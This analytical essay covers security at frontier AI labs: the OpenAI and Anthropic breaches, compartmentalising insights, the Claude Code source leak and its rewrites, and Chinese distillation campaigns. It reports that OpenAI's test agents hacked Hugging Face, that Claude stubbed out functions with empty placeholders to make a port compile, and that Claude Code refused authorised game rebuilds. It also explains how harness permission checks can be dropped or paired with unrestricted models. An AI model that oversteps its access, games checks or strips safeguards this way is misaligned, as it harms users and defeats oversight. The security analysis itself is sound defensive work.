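Some OpenAI employees had raised security concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Early in 2023, an intruder got into its internal messaging. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report, says that the intruder took design details from employees' discussions but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its AI. OpenAI told Reuters that the intruder saw only Slack channels open to the whole company. That limits the damage, but it also means that the stolen details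 were in discussions every employee could read. Later that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, gave some board members a memo entitled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

OpenAI disputes part of this account, saying that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain all its code, the model weights or other critical details of its models. One of the five sources confirmed that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. If OpenAI is right, an intruder in the monorepo could not copy a model. The intruder might still learn some of OpenAI's techniques, because the company says only that it keeps "much of" its most sensitive work elsewhere, and ordinary code can reveal how a company solves hard problems. Outsiders cannot check how OpenAI has divided the material.

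In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, the executive who oversees product development, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one person familiar with the matter. That is a large diversion of staff, even if it is temporary. It suggests that AI leaders can sometimes put security ahead of speed, although Will DePue, a researcher who left the company in April, had written that they "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The reassignment came only after serious incidents in July.

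### Intruders who borrow an employee's access

In one of those incidents, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron took over ChatGPT accounts belonging to several OpenAI employees and used them to enter internal systems, including the monorepo. India TV's *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems* reports that the last step went through an employee's account for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which was connected to the company's code. The researchers submitted a proposed change to prove they had access, then stopped.

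The researchers had used Anthropic's Claude to help develop the attack. Claude Opus 4.8 was not good enough, but Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, was. The operation took less than 72 hours from the first sign of a weakness. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem in about 14 hours and paid them $6,500. The attack did not require a disloyal employee, but limiting what each account could access would have reduced the damage from a hijacked account just as it would from a dishonest employee.

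Anthropic had a similar experience in the autumn. The start-up Cathedral Systems was looking for flaws under a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders to report them. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's staff tried for several days without breaking in, and its AI agents then succeeded in less than 12 hours through weaknesses in other companies' business software. They reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages. Cathedral says the messages included discussions of Anthropic's most advanced models.

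Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said that the material accessed included no source code or weights, that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the danger and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, studied the findings and called them serious, according to Inc. Russia. He thought they exposed a gap in how Anthropic deals with outside software suppliers. Even if Anthropic is right about its code and weights, an intruder who can read engineers' messages may learn valuable techniques from them.

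In another case at OpenAI, staff found an encrypted audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco on 30 September 2026. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, according to ANI's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*. Prosecutors allege that he hid the device about two days before staff found it, in a room he had no permission to enter. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* adds that security staff later found a second, similar device in his bag.

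Prosecutors also say he used an internal AI tool to look for executives' whereabouts and meetings, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. They have not proved these allegations in court or publicly established that the Saudi government was involved. If the allegations are true, an engineer already inside the company went to considerable trouble to hear what its executives said aloud, which better permissions on the codebase would not have prevented.

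### Protecting an idea that fits in a conversation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways in which algorithmic insights can leak. They define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which correspond to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. A company must first protect its weights well enough and then add measures for the insights. It can choose different levels for the two, for example SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. They describe what a company would probably need to protect a given insight from a given attacker, but do not recommend a particular level.

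Size explains much of the difference between the two tasks. The weights of a large model might take up a terabyte, while a 300-word explanation of a training technique takes up about 1,800 bytes. If a server can send out 400 kilobytes an hour, a thief needs about 285 years to extract the terabyte and 16 seconds to extract the explanation. An engineer could also memorise the explanation and repeat it to someone in two minutes.

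Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore base their approach on compartments. A compartment is a group of people, files and machines to which certain information is restricted. In the loosest form, people avoid discussing a project with colleagues who do not work on it, although nothing stops them. A stricter company sets permissions for every repository, folder and chat channel. With cryptographic separation, each project's files are encrypted with their own keys, so even an administrator who copies the files cannot read them without the right key.

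From ISL2 upwards, each level compartmentalises the insights more strictly, so fewer devices hold them and fewer people know all of them. The table shows how the burden grows.

| Level | Typical measures | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Basic security and good industry practice | Very little extra burden |
| ISL3 | Formal classification of data, a programme against insider threats, separate network zones, checks on suppliers | Noticeable, but manageable for a recognisably normal company |
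| ISL4 and ISL5 | Isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication | Likely to change how the whole organisation works |

The authors think that frontier developers can probably begin on ISL1 to ISL3 now. They expect the two highest levels to reduce productivity more than weight security does, because a company has to restrict people, conversations and documents as well as files. For example, an engineer whose training run fails in a puzzling way might not be allowed to ask whether another team has seen the same fault. Some of the measures at these levels may also be impossible without government help.

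Google's experience shows that a company can have controls like those in ISL3 and still fail to follow up what they record. Well before Ding's arrest, Google had restricted access, analysed employees' behaviour for signs of risk and trained them to protect secrets. These resemble several ISL3 measures, although the indictment has too little detail to tell whether Google would have met the whole level.

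### How the risk grows with the number of people

The risk of a leak rises with the number of people who have access to a secret. Suppose each person independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, a figure invented for illustration. If *p* is this chance and *n* is the number of people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Some actions, such as copying a protected file, may require two people, so a thief needs a willing partner. If *n* people have access and each is independently willing with probability *p*, the chance that at least two are willing is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), where the last term is the chance that exactly one is.

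| People with access | At least one leaks | At least two are willing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

With twenty times as many people, a leak by one person is about 13 times as likely, and the presence of two willing people is more than 200 times as likely, so a two-person rule is much more effective in a small group. The rule may fail less often than the figures in the last column suggest, because the two people also have to find each other and both have the right permissions. It may also fail more often, because a single dishonest employee might trick a busy colleague into approving something. The rule is useful for files and for changes to a live product, such as an edit to a system prompt, but it cannot protect a technique that one engineer remembers.

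The model also shows that compartments reduce the number of secrets lost but not the chance of a leak. If the company has 20 secrets and divides its 1,000 employees into 20 groups of 50, each of which knows one secret, the chance that somebody leaks is still 63 per cent, but a leaker can give away only one secret. The divided company loses an average of about one secret in the first year, compared with 12.6 for an open company where everyone knows all 20 and a leaker reveals everything.

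People's chances of leaking are not independent. A foreign recruiter may approach a whole team, colleagues may share a grievance about layoffs, and one flaw in a login system may expose many accounts at once, as it did in the Hacktron case. Suppose each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking in one bad year out of ten and no chance in the other nine. The average is still 0.1 per cent a year. For a group of 50, the chance of at least one leak in a randomly chosen year falls slightly, from 4.9 to 4.0 per cent, but the chance that at least two people are willing to leak rises more than sevenfold, from 0.12 to 0.89 per cent. Assuming independence therefore overstates the protection that a two-person rule gives a small team.

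The chance of a leak also differs between people and may rise with access, because an engineer who knows every important technique is a more attractive target than one who knows a single tool. Mistakes can expose information however loyal the staff are, as with the leaked source code of Anthropic's Claude Code. The model is useful for comparing arrangements, but not for predicting how many leaks a real company should expect.

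### What a company loses by closing its doors

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract employees and partly because they believe it leads to breakthroughs. Many AI researchers come from universities, where people discuss their work freely, and some would rather work elsewhere than ask permission to read a colleague's results. Stricter vetting would slow recruitment and could exclude many foreign researchers.

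Jacob Coxon, who worked at both companies and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, thinks they should accept this drawback. He said in a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He called for mandatory background checks and possibly hiring restrictions like those at defence companies. NDTV reports no evidence for his claim about spies, so it is better evidence of his concern than of how many spies there are.

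The Ding case gives only limited support to pre-employment checks. He had lived in the United States since 2010 and began copying files three years after he joined Google, so an initial check might have found nothing. Later checks for undisclosed business interests had a better chance of finding something. By the end of May 2023 he was running his own company while still employed at Google, and in November he promoted it at an investor conference.

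Openness can also help people find errors, because an engineer who reads another team's code may notice a fault that the team missed. Goertzel and Pitt's argument that a closed group has too few critics applies inside a company too. But OpenAI's record shows that access alone is not enough. Employees often modified internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers stress-test new models, but three people told Reuters that the company had not reviewed the tools regularly and had not always tested the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now conducts regular reviews. A few reviewers assigned to check a system may find more faults than a thousand colleagues who can merely look at it, and a company can give those reviewers access while keeping the code closed to other staff.

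Safety research is harder to fit into compartments. To find out why a model behaves dangerously, a researcher may need to know how one team collected the training data, how another trained the refusals, and what a third changed shortly before release. If the company hides this information, safety staff have to test a system they do not understand, which would weaken the safeguards that the secrecy was supposed to protect. The company can give selected safety researchers access to every relevant compartment, but it also has to watch them closely, since a spy would especially want to recruit them.

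Employees who report wrongdoing need a similar overview. Someone who sees only a small part of a project may not realise that the whole is dangerous, and limits on communication can make it harder to tell a regulator or even a colleague. The public knows about the monorepo largely through people who knew OpenAI's practices from the inside. A company that introduces strict compartments should therefore give staff a protected way to raise concerns with someone who can see into all of them. However, open access did not ensure that OpenAI listened. Some staff who warned its leaders came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors.

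These benefits justify broad access to ordinary code and safety findings, but not letting every engineer read the details of an unreleased training method. Separate repositories, chat channels and meetings for a frontier developer's most valuable projects seem worth the inconvenience, as long as reviewers and safety staff can get in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that protecting a few "crown jewels" may not be enough, because important insights spread so easily. A boundary around a project should therefore cover its notes and discussions as well as its main files. The case for ISL4 or ISL5 is weaker for now, because those levels would certainly disrupt daily work a great deal. A company should have a specific secret and a specific state threat in mind before it accepts them.

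### AI agents that can read the whole codebase

OpenAI's monorepo was dense and complicated, which may once have discouraged thieves, because someone with a stolen account could spend weeks working out which parts mattered. AI agents can now search that much material quickly and condense what they find into a few pages, which are much easier to take out unnoticed than the code itself. Each compromised account in an open codebase is therefore more dangerous than it used to be, which strengthens the argument for compartments.

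Companies also give such agents to their own engineers, who become more productive when an agent can find an answer anywhere in the codebase. Unless the agent checks the user's permissions for every document, it can bypass the compartments by repeating or summarising restricted material to people who aren't allowed to open it. Even with those checks, whoever takes over an employee's agent gains some or all of that employee's access, as the Hacktron researchers did through Codex. A company can reduce the risk by giving an agent only the files it needs for a task and withdrawing access afterwards. This slows some work, because the agent will sometimes need a file it wasn't given.

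The leak model also fits agents poorly. Engineers differ in their loyalties and habits, but copies of one agent share the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one may work on all. Agents can also cause harm without an outsider taking them over. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. A two-person rule would offer little protection if two copies of the same agent could approve each other's requests, so at least one approval should come from a human.

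The same technology can reduce the work of monitoring. Google had a record of Ding's uploads from the beginning, but checking every employee's transfers by hand would take a huge amount of work. An agent could compare each upload with the person's duties and pass any that look out of place to an investigator. Ding had disguised his material, so the agent might have missed the first few uploads. But he kept uploading for almost a year, and even a warning halfway through would have come more than a year before Google found out.

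## Leaked source code and its rewrites: Claude Code

Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding agent, Claude Code, in a routine update. Claude Code lets an AI model edit files and run commands on the user's computer, and the leaked code included the checks that require the user's permission before the model acts. By the next morning, copies had spread across GitHub, and a developer had used AI to rewrite the core of the program in another programming language.

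### A debugging file in a routine update

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code through npm, a public registry where developers download software. Companies usually compress such programs before release, which makes them hard to read, but this release included a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed program to the original code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive of the full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, quickly noticed the leak, which The Hacker News (2026) put at nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines.

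Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day. It blamed human error in packaging the release and said no sensitive customer data or credentials had been exposed. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said the release process had a few manual steps and "we didn't do one of the steps correctly" (Business Standard's *Claude Code leak*, 2026). He said that nobody had lost their job and that the remedy was more automation, with Claude checking the results (Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language*).

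Automatically blocking the publication of any package that contains a source map is a sensible remedy, since it would take engineers almost no time. But Anthropic had reason to add such a check earlier. Axios reports that Claude Code's source had already leaked once, just over a year before. Days before the second leak, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of its unreleased Mythos model.

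### The program around the model

Engineers call a program like Claude Code a harness. When a user types a request, the harness sends it with standing instructions to the model on Anthropic's servers. The model replies with an answer or a request to use a tool, for example to open a file. The harness checks whether the tool use is allowed and, if so, runs the tool on the user's computer and sends the result back to the model. This loop continues until the task is finished.

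*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that Claude Code assembles its system prompt from 12 to 15 named sections. Some, such as the rules and tool descriptions, stay the same, while others change with the user's files and settings. Claude Code gives the model 43 tools and has three layers of permission checks. It first compares a proposed action with fixed patterns, then has a language model judge the risk, and finally asks the user. OpenAI's Codex has four layers, including a sandbox, a restricted area enforced by the operating system.

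These checks mainly protect the user from the agent, which may misunderstand a request or follow hostile instructions hidden in a web page. They do much less to stop a user who wants to cause harm. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) classes an instruction in a project file as a preference and a permission rule as a real control. The user can switch off every protection it compares, including the sandbox, except a policy managed by their organisation. Someone who wanted to run Claude Code with few checks therefore didn't need the leaked source.

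### Which safeguards a rewrite can drop

The leak did not include any model. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, notes that the files belonged to the software that interacts with the models. Paul Price, founder of the security firm Code Wall, said that the weights and training data were not leaked and called the leak "more embarrassing than detrimental", according to Live in the Future. Anthropic runs its classifiers on its own servers, so requests from a rewritten harness that still calls Claude must pass through those classifiers.

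| Safeguard | Where it operates | In a rewrite that calls Claude | In a rewrite that calls another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission checks | User's computer | Only if the rewriter keeps them | Only if the rewriter keeps them |
| Standing instructions in the harness | User's computer, which sends them to the model | Only if the rewriter keeps them | Only if the rewriter keeps them |
| An organisation's managed policy | User's computer | Only if the rewriter supports it | Only if the rewriter supports it |
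| Trained refusals | The model's weights | Claude's remain | Whatever the other model has |
| Anthropic's filters and logs | Anthropic's servers | Remain | Absent |

The more serious risk, shown in the last column, is that someone could connect a rewritten harness to an open-weight model that others have already fine-tuned to answer every request. The result would be an agent that can act on a computer without any of Anthropic's safeguards. The leak made the harness for such an agent better and cheaper, though it did not make the model more capable. A rewrite can also endanger the people who install it. If its author left out the check that asks before deleting files, users may still assume it is there because the original has it.

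### One takedown notice and 8,100 repositories

On the evening of the leak, Anthropic sent GitHub a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that copyright holders can use to have material removed from websites. According to Ars Technica, the notice listed one repository with the leaked code and nearly 100 forks, copies that stay linked to the original. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories.

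Since *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), GitHub has left forks online unless a takedown notice explicitly includes them. But the notice about the leaked Claude Code source alleged that all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the original repository, so GitHub removed the whole network. That network included Anthropic's official public repository for Claude Code, and many developers lost access to legitimate forks of it that contained no leaked code. Some reports therefore overstated how many copies of the leaked code were circulating. PYMNTS's *Claude Leak Leaves Anthropic Fighting to Protect Its Edge* (2026), for example, relayed a figure of more than 8,000 copies and adaptations.

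Anthropic called the wider removal unintended and narrowed its request to the one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub restored the other repositories. Copies of the leaked code remained easy to find on GitHub, and others appeared on Codeberg, a German platform outside the direct reach of the American law, according to *Anthropic affirme que son avis DMCA visant à lutter contre la diffusion*. Withdrawing version 2.1.88 from npm could not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

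### Rewriting a program to avoid its copyright

Sigrid Jin, a South Korean developer, reacted to the takedowns by publishing a Python version of Claude Code before sunrise. Shrivastava, in *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again*, reports that Jin rebuilt the core architecture with an AI tool called oh-my-codex. The project, Claw-Code, became the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history. Jenkins counts 100,000 bookmarks, while Futurism reports almost 100,000 forks, so one of them may have confused the two measures.

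Copyright covers a program's text, the particular way its programmers wrote it, but not its function. If it covered function, the first company to write a spreadsheet program could have stopped everyone else from making one for decades. Anyone can therefore write another coding agent that asks before it deletes a file, but they can't copy Anthropic's code for doing so. Translating that code line by line into Python may still count as an unauthorised adaptation.

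Companies reduce this legal risk with a clean-room rewrite. One team studies the original and describes what it does, and a second team, which has never seen the code, writes a new program from the description. Any similarities should then come from the shared function. Botmonster Tech's *The Claude Code source leak* (2026) calls Claw-Code a clean-room rewrite, but the project's own disclaimer suggests that it started with the leaked files. The disclaimer describes the leak as part of the project's background and says that the repository is "now centred on Python source" rather than those files.

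AI makes the separation easy to imitate, since one agent could write the description and another, with no access to the first agent's files, could write the program. No court has decided whether that is enough, and the second agent's model may have been trained on the leaked code. Jenkins thinks Claw-Code probably lacks originality and so counts as a derivative work, though she stresses that the question is untested in court. Anthropic's claim may also have a weakness, because about 90 per cent of Claude Code was reportedly written with Claude Code, and American copyright requires a human author.

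Copyright is poorly suited to protecting safeguards. It gives Anthropic the same claim against a copy that keeps the safeguards as against one that removes them, and no claim against an independently written agent that lacks permission checks. Claw-Code was still online at the end of April.

### How cheap rewriting has become

The best-documented example of an AI rewrite comes from Anthropic. Claude Code runs on Bun, a program for executing JavaScript that Anthropic acquired in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026), Bun's creator, describes how he used AI to move Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and the rewrite took 11 days with one engineer supervising.

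Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with an early version of Claude Fable 5. He tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for faults and a fourth made the corrections. Up to about 64 copies worked at once. The first full version produced around 16,000 errors when compiled into a runnable program. Once it ran, Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, were used to find where it still behaved differently from the original. The tests worked for the new version because they were written in a third language.

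The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents a line. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic and was using its product, so he has an interest in a good result. But the port is in use, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in the Claude Code program on his computer.

At the same price per line, rewriting the 512,000 leaked lines of Claude Code would cost about $158,000. This is a rough guide, because Sumner had advantages that a stranger with leaked code may lack. He was authorised to do the port, knew the source thoroughly and had a very large set of tests. He also asked for a close, mechanical translation. Anthropic was free to translate its own program this way, but doing so would be legally risky for anyone else. Jin's overnight version avoided much of the work by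 covering only the core.

The port also shows how a rewrite could lose safeguards by accident. Early on, when Sumner asked Claude to get every part of the program to compile, it replaced some functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He had to change the instructions to stop this. The finished port had 19 known faults that the tests had missed, all since fixed. In one, a line looked the same in both languages, but Rust removed it from the version that went to users. If that line had been a permission check, it would have worked during development but been missing from the released product. Tests can catch such a loss only if someone has written a test for the safeguard, and a person rewriting leaked code has little reason to write one.

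AI companies can try to stop their models from doing this kind of work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* that developers complained in November 2026 that Claude Code was refusing to recreate existing games, even for clients who had commissioned the work. A model often cannot distinguish an authorised port from an unauthorised one, so a broad refusal also blocks people like Sumner. A refusal by Claude Code would not have stopped Jin, who used OpenAI's Codex and said that free credit for xAI's Grok had "greatly helped".

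### What secrecy can still protect

Some checks work better when their targets don't know about them. According to Botmonster Tech, the leak exposed defences against distillation, so anyone attempting distillation can now look for that code and remove it or work around it. The security firm Tanium warned that attackers would also study how Claude Code handles local files and implements its guardrails.

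But Claude Code was never well hidden, because it runs on customers' computers. Outside developers had partly reconstructed the code before the leak, and Anthropic had already sent a takedown notice over it. A hidden check in such a program can delay a skilled opponent, but Anthropic cannot rely on it for long. The same check is much better protected on Anthropic's own servers, where users cannot read it and engineers can change it as soon as someone learns how it works. Secrecy is more useful for the training code in a repository like OpenAI's, because no customer needs a copy.

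The leak also revealed things the public had reason to know. Developers found that Claude Code checked users' messages for swearing and recorded it as a sign of frustration. Cherny confirmed this and said the company used it to judge whether people were having a good experience. Others reported a mode that hides the agent's traces when it contributes to open-source projects, which matters to anyone deciding whether to trust those contributions.

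But outsiders don't always need the source code to find a serious fault. When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again before running a command, it saves the approved command in the project's folder, often including any password in it. Many users later publish the whole folder. The security firm GitGuardian found 31,088 different passwords and keys exposed this way, of which 5,343 still worked, according to InternetUA's *Claude Code допоміг злити на GitHub 31 тисячу паролів і ключів* (2026). People had been reporting the problem since August 2025, and Anthropic had closed many of the reports without fixing it. The source code became public seven months after the first reports, and the fault was still there more than seven months later.

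Outside scrutiny therefore helps only if the developer acts on it, but there is still a strong case for letting outsiders review permission checks. A well-designed check, such as a sandbox enforced by the operating system, should hold even against an attacker who has read its code. Anthropic would lose little safety by letting outside reviewers read that part of Claude Code, and it could keep its abuse-detection rules private on its servers. Its commercial reasons for secrecy are stronger, since the leak also showed competitors how the agent works and what unreleased features Anthropic had built.

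## Rebuilding a model from its answers: the distillation campaigns of 2025 and 2026

A competitor can imitate Claude without its weights or the source code of Claude Code by using distillation, which means training its own model on Claude's answers. This is hard to prevent because the answers are what customers pay for. In 2026 Anthropic, and later three US government agencies, accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Anthropic and the White House also claimed that models built this way lack safeguards, but offered much less evidence for that.

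### How a student model learns from a teacher

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model. Engineers first collect prompts that cover the skills they want the student to learn, such as fixing faults in a program. They send the prompts to the teacher, record its answers and train the student to reproduce them. Outsiders who use an API normally receive only text, so this training is ordinary fine-tuning with the teacher's answers as the examples (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*).

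A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If *x* is the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the student's loss is

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁), summed over *t* = 1 to *n*.

Here *p* is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. The loss would be zero if *p* were 1 for every token. Training changes the student's weights in small steps that reduce the loss.

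Suppose the prompt is "Is 91 a prime number?" and the teacher answers "7 × 13, so no". The table uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms, and leaves out the comma.

| Teacher's token | Student's probability before training | Loss | Student's probability after training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| × | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 13 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
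| so | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| no | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Whole answer | | 4.24 | | 0.94 |

More than half of the initial loss comes from "7", the token to which the student gave the lowest probability. Each training step raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, which is 0.9 for "7" and only 0.1 for "so". *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) likewise concludes that poorly predicted tokens dominate what a student learns.

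The example also shows why distillers value reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its final answer. If the teacher had replied only "no", the student would have learned nothing about finding factors. It might have learned to say "no" more often, which is the right answer for 75 of the numbers from 1 to 100. The trace contains a method that the student can use on other numbers. People can write such explanations too, but this is slow and, according to the same paper, human-written reasoning sometimes works poorly as training material.

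The teacher model can also grade the student model's work. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, describes how a distiller can ask a strong model to explain its grading, including its criteria and how it finds errors. It adds that developers use the same methods for benign purposes.

### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

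Accusations against Chinese companies began before Anthropic's report. In early 2025, soon after an app from the Chinese company DeepSeek became the most downloaded free iPhone app, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation. OpenAI investigated several companies, including DeepSeek, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

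Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three laboratories.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What the laboratory was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |
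| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

Anthropic did not say how many of the 24,000 accounts each laboratory used, except that Moonshot used hundreds. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, made only about 1 per cent of the exchanges.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the laboratories went through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

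To identify the companies, Anthropic used internet addresses, information attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It says some of this information matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and that it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Thousands of unconnected customers would be unlikely to switch together like this, though the switch does not by itself identify the company behind the accounts.

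### What the US agencies added, and how the companies replied

In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*.

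On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it.

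China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, quotes the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral, commonly used technique and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory, and an AFP report in The Straits Times, *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, includes no reply from the other five. Javaheri and colleagues note that DeepSeek's researchers rebutted the earlier accusation about their R1 model in 2025.

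Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* objects that the agencies provided no evidence. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, but outsiders do have little evidence they can check. Anthropic published numbers and described its methods but did not release the underlying records. It has a good reason, since the records would help distillers avoid detection, but it also competes with the companies it accuses.

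Some details of the advisory are puzzling. The agencies say that DeepSeek gathered data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list of teacher models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. DeepSeek also released R1 at the start of 2025, before most of the listed models existed. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but they should have said which. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can use without an account.

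It is even harder to know how much the campaigns helped. Developers first train a large model on trillions of tokens of text, so a few billion distilled tokens would be a small part of its training data. But they could matter a great deal in the later stages, when the model learns to reason and use tools. Only the model's developer could measure the effect, by training the same model with and without the distilled answers. The public evidence makes it likely that at least some of the accused companies collected Claude's answers on a large scale, but it does not show that their models owe most of their abilities to those answers.

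### Do distilled models lack safeguards?

Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the protections that American companies build against uses such as developing biological weapons, but its post includes no measurements of the safety of distilled models. Kratsios went further in an April 2026 memo, writing that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he was also concerned about mechanisms that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", which is a separate issue from whether a model will help someone make a weapon.

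There is good theoretical reason to expect some loss, because the student learns only from the recorded answers. If a company collects a million answers about coding, hardly any will be refusals, so training on them does little to teach the student to refuse anything. Anthropic's filters and logs do not pass to the student. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) states that distilled models often fail to inherit safe behaviour such as resistance to jailbreaking, but it cites other research for this and does not test it.

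But a developer can also use distillation to teach a model to avoid certain topics. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from such topics. The same method would work for questions about nerve agents if a company included the teacher's refusals in the training data. A student model that lacks a safeguard has therefore usually never acquired it, rather than had it deliberately removed, and whether it acquires one depends on its developer.

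In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, published a comparison of DeepSeek and American models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also found that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

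These differences are large, but they do not show that distillation caused them. CAISI compared finished models from companies that differ in how much safety training they do, how hard they test for jailbreaks and what their governments require. DeepSeek might have produced an equally compliant model without training on any of Claude's or GPT's answers.

A fairer test would use two copies of one model. Researchers would train one on a teacher model's answers to ordinary coding and maths questions, and the other on answers to the same questions from another source, such as human experts. If both became equally willing to help with harmful requests, the cause would be fine-tuning in general, which Casper and colleagues say can weaken safeguards even when its purpose is harmless. The researchers would then give both copies the same safety training. If they ended up equally safe, distillation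 would have left no lasting defect, and the remaining difference between companies would come from how much safety training each chose to do.

On present evidence, missing safety training more likely explains most of the gap. Distillation still matters because it makes strong abilities cheaper to develop, so more companies can build capable models, including companies that spend little on safety. The risk is greater when such a company publishes the weights.

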